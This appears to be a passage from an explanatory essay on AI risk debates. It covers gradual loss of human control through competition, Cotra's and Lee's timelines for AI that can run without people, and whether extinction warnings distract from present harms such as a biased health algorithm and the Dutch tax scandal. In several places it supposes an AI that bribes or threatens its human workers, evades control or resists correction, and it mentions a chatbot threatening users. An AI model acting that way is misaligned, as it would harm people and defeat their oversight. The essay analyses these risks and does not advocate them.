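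At this point they have lost a little money and not much control. But they then face the same choice about which lorries to buy, whom to employ and whether to merge, and each time fewer managers know the business well enough to overrule the AI. A company that wanted its managers back would lose contracts while it retrained them. In another 80,000 Hours episode, the host suggested, and his guest David Duvenaud agreed, that offices and factories might eventually be designed around AI, so that a person who took part would slow the work down and introduce errors that the AI had to correct.

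A law that made both companies keep the checks would return each to £10 million. It would have to apply to foreign competitors too, and a manager could satisfy it without having any real control by approving every bid unread. The figures could also be wrong. Bales notes that AI agents may be so unreliable that tools controlled by people do better, in which case competition would keep the managers in their jobs. He also points out that companies may switch to a system that makes more mistakes than people if it is cheaper.

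Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide takes this process to its extreme. Robots gain legal rights and do nearly all the work, and people become a small minority of consumers and voters. Solar panels pay better than crops, so they gradually replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. For that to happen, people would have to keep losing political arguments for years, including arguments over their own access to food. That makes starvation hard to believe, but far less would have to go wrong for people to lose influence permanently.

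### What have people handed over so far?

Unreliability has been one obstacle to handing work over to AI. In March 2023 Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a person filling in a form on a website gets about 99.99% of the steps right, while AI managed something like 80% or 90% on many tasks. Even at 90% a step, a system would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 12% of the time.

Test scores are also a poor guide to how useful AI is at work. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a trial by METR, a research organisation she has since joined. METR let only some of the software developers use AI, and those developers finished their tasks more slowly than the others. Cotra expected that result to change, but she said that even perfect scores on the tests available at the time would not have convinced her that a system could threaten the world.

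In a 2026 post about automation on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that AI agents were clearly making AI companies more productive and could already work for long periods and give instructions to other agents. But no major industry could yet produce anything without people, and she thought AI research would probably stop within weeks if agents had to do all of it.

If she is right, AI companies still need people's work, but those people may make many or few of the decisions. Cotra would like companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, which would give a clearer picture of how much people still decide. Companies did not report this figure when she gave the October 2025 interview. She would find a series of figures more useful than a single one because she wants to see how quickly companies are giving AI authority over larger decisions.

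### When might AI manage without people?

In March 2023 Cotra thought AI that could transform the world might be anywhere from a few years to more than 15 years away. In the later interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded on 20 October 2025 and released in February 2026, she expected that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely on a computer. Within perhaps another year or two, it could run its own supply chain, with robots that mine the raw materials, operate the chip factories and make repairs.

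Cotra has since moved towards earlier dates, at least for software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, she wrote that the forecasts she had made in January for the whole year already looked much too conservative. Her Planned Obsolescence post about automation describes three stages. In the first, AI can keep an industry going without people, but very badly. In the second, the industry would suffer more from losing its AI than from losing its people. In the third, output would rise if the people left. Cotra thought AI research was very close to the first stage and might reach the third within about five years. Once the production of chips, power and robots had also reached the third stage, she wrote, AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

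The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robots and self-driving cars, thinks the physical part will take much longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. Lee gave this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median was 50 years. His example is a delivery robot, a box on wheels, that worked well on a university campus. Six years later its maker had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee also doubts that robots will soon match human hands or last as long between repairs. Cotra replied that robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI is improving quickly, and that the chip shortage gives companies a strong reason to automate the factories.

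Lee's delivery robot is a good reason to distrust forecasts of rapid progress in machinery, but it matters less for loss of control than for extinction. AI could be making people's important decisions while it still needed people to keep it running. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants someone to track that number because if it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to bribe or threaten enough of them.

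### Getting out of the race

If competition makes people give up control, an obvious answer is for everyone to slow down together. *Is it time for a pause?*, a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog written mainly by Cotra and Kelsey Piper, supported slowing down but had doubts about the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter. Perhaps only OpenAI could have trained anything larger than GPT-4 in that time. Its competitors could have used the six months to catch up, and OpenAI might then have hurried even more. The post favored regular outside audits and said the most important pause would come just before the development of a model able to make humans obsolete.

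The leading companies plan instead to use AI to make AI safe. Once AI can do most of their research, they would shift much of that work from making AI more capable to solving alignment and strengthening defences. In the October 2025 interview, Cotra was fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to control the next, but she thought there might be as little as a year to do it. According to the episode's summary, no company has promised any particular share of its AI's work to safety. A company that committed half would be at a competitive disadvantage, like the freight company that kept its managers.

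## Do warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Unlike the other four contributors, Smith came to the subject through harm that AI has already done. Data & Society lists four pieces of her work, all from before the 2023 argument. The latest is a February 2022 article for the magazine Slate, and another is a 2021 discussion of how official assessments of algorithms could take account of the harm those algorithms cause. Smith doesn't appear to have published anything about extinction risk, so the case below comes from other people, and she may not agree with all of it.

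In October 2021 Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, another research group, commented on an American plan to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on shared computing for AI researchers. AI Now's summary, *Democratize AI?* (2021), reports that they objected that the government would have to rent the computers from the same few technology companies whose power it wanted to limit. They also asked the government to face the evidence that large AI systems discriminate against marginalised groups and damage the climate. The summary names no individual authors, so it isn't evidence of Smith's own views, but it does show that this side of the debate is concerned with who controls AI as well as with biased software.

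People who want more attention for present harms tend to make three claims together: that AI already does serious harm, that the harm is catastrophic for some of the people affected, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from it. To show serious harm, someone has to trace a bad outcome to an AI system and count the people affected. To show catastrophe, they also have to find out what happened to those people's health, homes or income. The claim about attention is the hardest to show, because nobody can observe how much attention, money or legislation present harms would have received without the warnings of extinction.

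### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-documented cases of serious harm. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. At the hospital in this study, the software gave every patient a risk score. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

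The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Although sick people usually cost more, Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015. The Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, 58% more than the White patients' 1.2, but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Software that predicted these costs perfectly would still have underestimated how sick the Black patients were.

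Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the score that put a patient into the programme, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A simple count by race would have missed the problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of the programme, so the software might even have seemed to favour them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests several reasons why nobody caught the mistake. The developers may not have realised how far unequal access would distort the cost data, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment.

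The data came from a single hospital, but the software was typical of tools used on about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. This is good evidence of serious harm but weaker evidence of catastrophe, because the study mainly compares how sick patients were at the same score, not what later happened to those who did and didn't get help.

The case is in the past, and it doesn't show how often today's systems make the same mistake. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the software predicted reduced the bias by 84%. Researchers still use the case to test ways of catching such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity, which compares possible targets for a prediction, such as costs or chronic illnesses, and helps developers choose the fairer one. It worked on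 the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available, so a hospital could run this kind of check fairly cheaply if it chose to.

### Catastrophic for whom?

A Dutch case is better evidence of catastrophe. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), an essay for Time, describes how the Dutch tax authority used AI to create risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud and told them to pay back large sums. This pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, which was a catastrophe for them. It is hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the AI, since officials chose to trust the profiles and demand the money.

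Rogue AI in Bengio's sense, however, has to be catastrophic on a far larger scale than the Dutch case, which ruined thousands of lives. So the Dutch case doesn't by itself show that present harms are as urgent as extinction. That depends on how likely extinction is and what anyone can do about it.

If there is a 5% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, far more than any harm AI has done so far. The median answer in the surveys of AI researchers is close to 5%, although those surveys also counted some lesser disasters. Someone who accepts the figure and thinks that work done now could reduce it even slightly will probably put extinction first, however much they care about the Dutch families. Those who put present harms first can reply that the 5% is a guess and that nobody knows whether today's safety work will lower it, whereas a hospital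 can correct its software this year.

Much of the disagreement about whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms is a disagreement about how likely extinction is. If it is very unlikely, almost any attention it gets is wasted, but if it is fairly likely, the warnings are worth making even if they draw some attention from present harms.

### The complaint in 2023

In May 2023, after Hinton warned publicly about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on present problems. They noted that experts had been warning about those problems for years. The following month, the journal Nature told its readers in an editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how society judges risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering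 narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Most of these critics asserted that the warnings were a distraction without explaining how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie gave an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the Noema essay that rejected comparisons with species wiped out by more intelligent ones. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so if enough prominent people talk about extinction, everyone else will too, and they will have less time for other things.

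Attention is limited, but warnings of extinction don't necessarily draw it away from biased software. A newspaper article about extinction might replace one about football. It might also interest a reader in AI for the first time and lead them to learn about the Dutch families.

Britain's House of Lords has also made this complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe, and said the fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material. The article adds that neither side of the debate pays enough attention to poorer countries such as Kenya, where organised misinformation was already a problem before large language models.

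### Two replies

Tegmark replied to the complaint in his essay comparing superintelligence to an approaching asteroid. He listed more than a dozen other problems with AI, including discrimination, mass surveillance, unemployment and autonomous weapons, and wrote that he wanted all of them to get more attention. But he thought that keeping quiet about extinction was like refusing to mention an asteroid because it might distract people from climate change. He argued that the other problems would stop mattering if everyone died.

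The asteroid comparison gives a good reason not to keep quiet about a danger that is real and fairly likely. But critics of the warnings mostly deny that the danger from AI is either, so the comparison assumes much of what they dispute. It also doesn't show whether the warnings take attention from anything else. Unlike astronomers warning of an asteroid, some of the people warning about AI run the companies that make it, and critics suspected them of using talk of extinction to advertise their products or influence regulation.

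Brauner and Chan, doctoral researchers in Oxford and Montreal, had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures. They answered that most signatories, including themselves, were academics who didn't work for industry. Their main reply was that present harms and extinction risk share some causes, so work on one can help with the other.

One shared cause is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what people intend. Their example is the health software, which did well at predicting cost when its users wanted to know about need. Another is that companies and governments are in a hurry and rarely face consequences. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI to be more efficient. Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies:

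- more democratic control over the computing power and data that developers use
- independent audits of AI companies
- human oversight of critical decisions
- more spending on safety, transparency and research into AI's effects on society, and less on making AI smarter

Audits are probably the best example of a remedy for both present harms and extinction risks. They have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they could also check for signs that a system can copy itself or get around human control.

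The causes are only partly alike, however. The health software had no plans of its own, so once people noticed that it was predicting the wrong thing, they could change its target without resistance. Yudkowsky and Tegmark worry about systems that could resist such changes. The tests also differ, because an auditor looking for racial bias needs medical records and one looking for deception needs quite different experiments. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes diverge. A government that sets up one audit office for both will still have to decide how to divide its staff.

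### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether warnings of extinction change what people worry about. The experiments took place between February and June 2024 and involved 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

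Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

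The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People who had read them in the first experiment also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction should have lowered that rating. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

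One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, found no such drop. The paper's title therefore overstates the result a little. The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction, but they don't rule out a small effect. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

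Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found something similar. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

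These results may not apply to months of news coverage, since participants read only five short items. They were also volunteers from a paid survey website, balanced by gender and political views but not a random sample of the public. And participants could rate themselves very worried about everything at once, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose which problem to put first.

### Money and laws

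*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence that warnings of extinction don't distract individuals from present harms, but notes that public concern is not the same as funding or legislation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. That could happen even if voters cared about those harms as much as ever.

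The actions of governments and funders in the months after the extinction statement give mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held a few days later gave present harms less attention. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. That division is reasonable if those processes are effective, but it still meant that the prime minister's summit and the media coverage it drew focused mostly on existential risk.

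In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American funder, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. So the warnings clearly didn't end all such funding. But foundations often take months to agree a grant, and interest in every aspect of AI was rising after ChatGPT. A few grants aren't enough to tell whether the league would have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, or whether the warnings helped it.

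### Stories that are easy to tell

Some critics blamed the news media rather than the people giving the warnings. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thinks existential risk dominates the conversation partly because sensational claims bring for-profit media more views, clicks and revenue, according to *Mhairi Aitken*, Thinking Digital's page about her conference talk. This is plausible, but a motive to exaggerate doesn't show how much newspapers exaggerated. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes.

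Warnings of extinction may also draw more attention simply because they are easier to tell as stories. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), based on interviews from before the release of ChatGPT, an expert from the arts and humanities said that Tegmark and Bostrom had written wonderful stories about how AGI might go wrong. The stories made the subject easy to talk about, the expert said, but that didn't mean the greatest risk was there. The health software is harder to turn into a story with a villain and an ending, because its harm came from a badly chosen column in a table of data, and it takes several paragraphs to explain why anyone should be angry.

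Critics also objected that the same few people kept telling the stories about AI. The Guardian did give one of its five places to Smith, though under a headline about destroying the world. Nobody seems to have measured how the feature affected readers' opinions.
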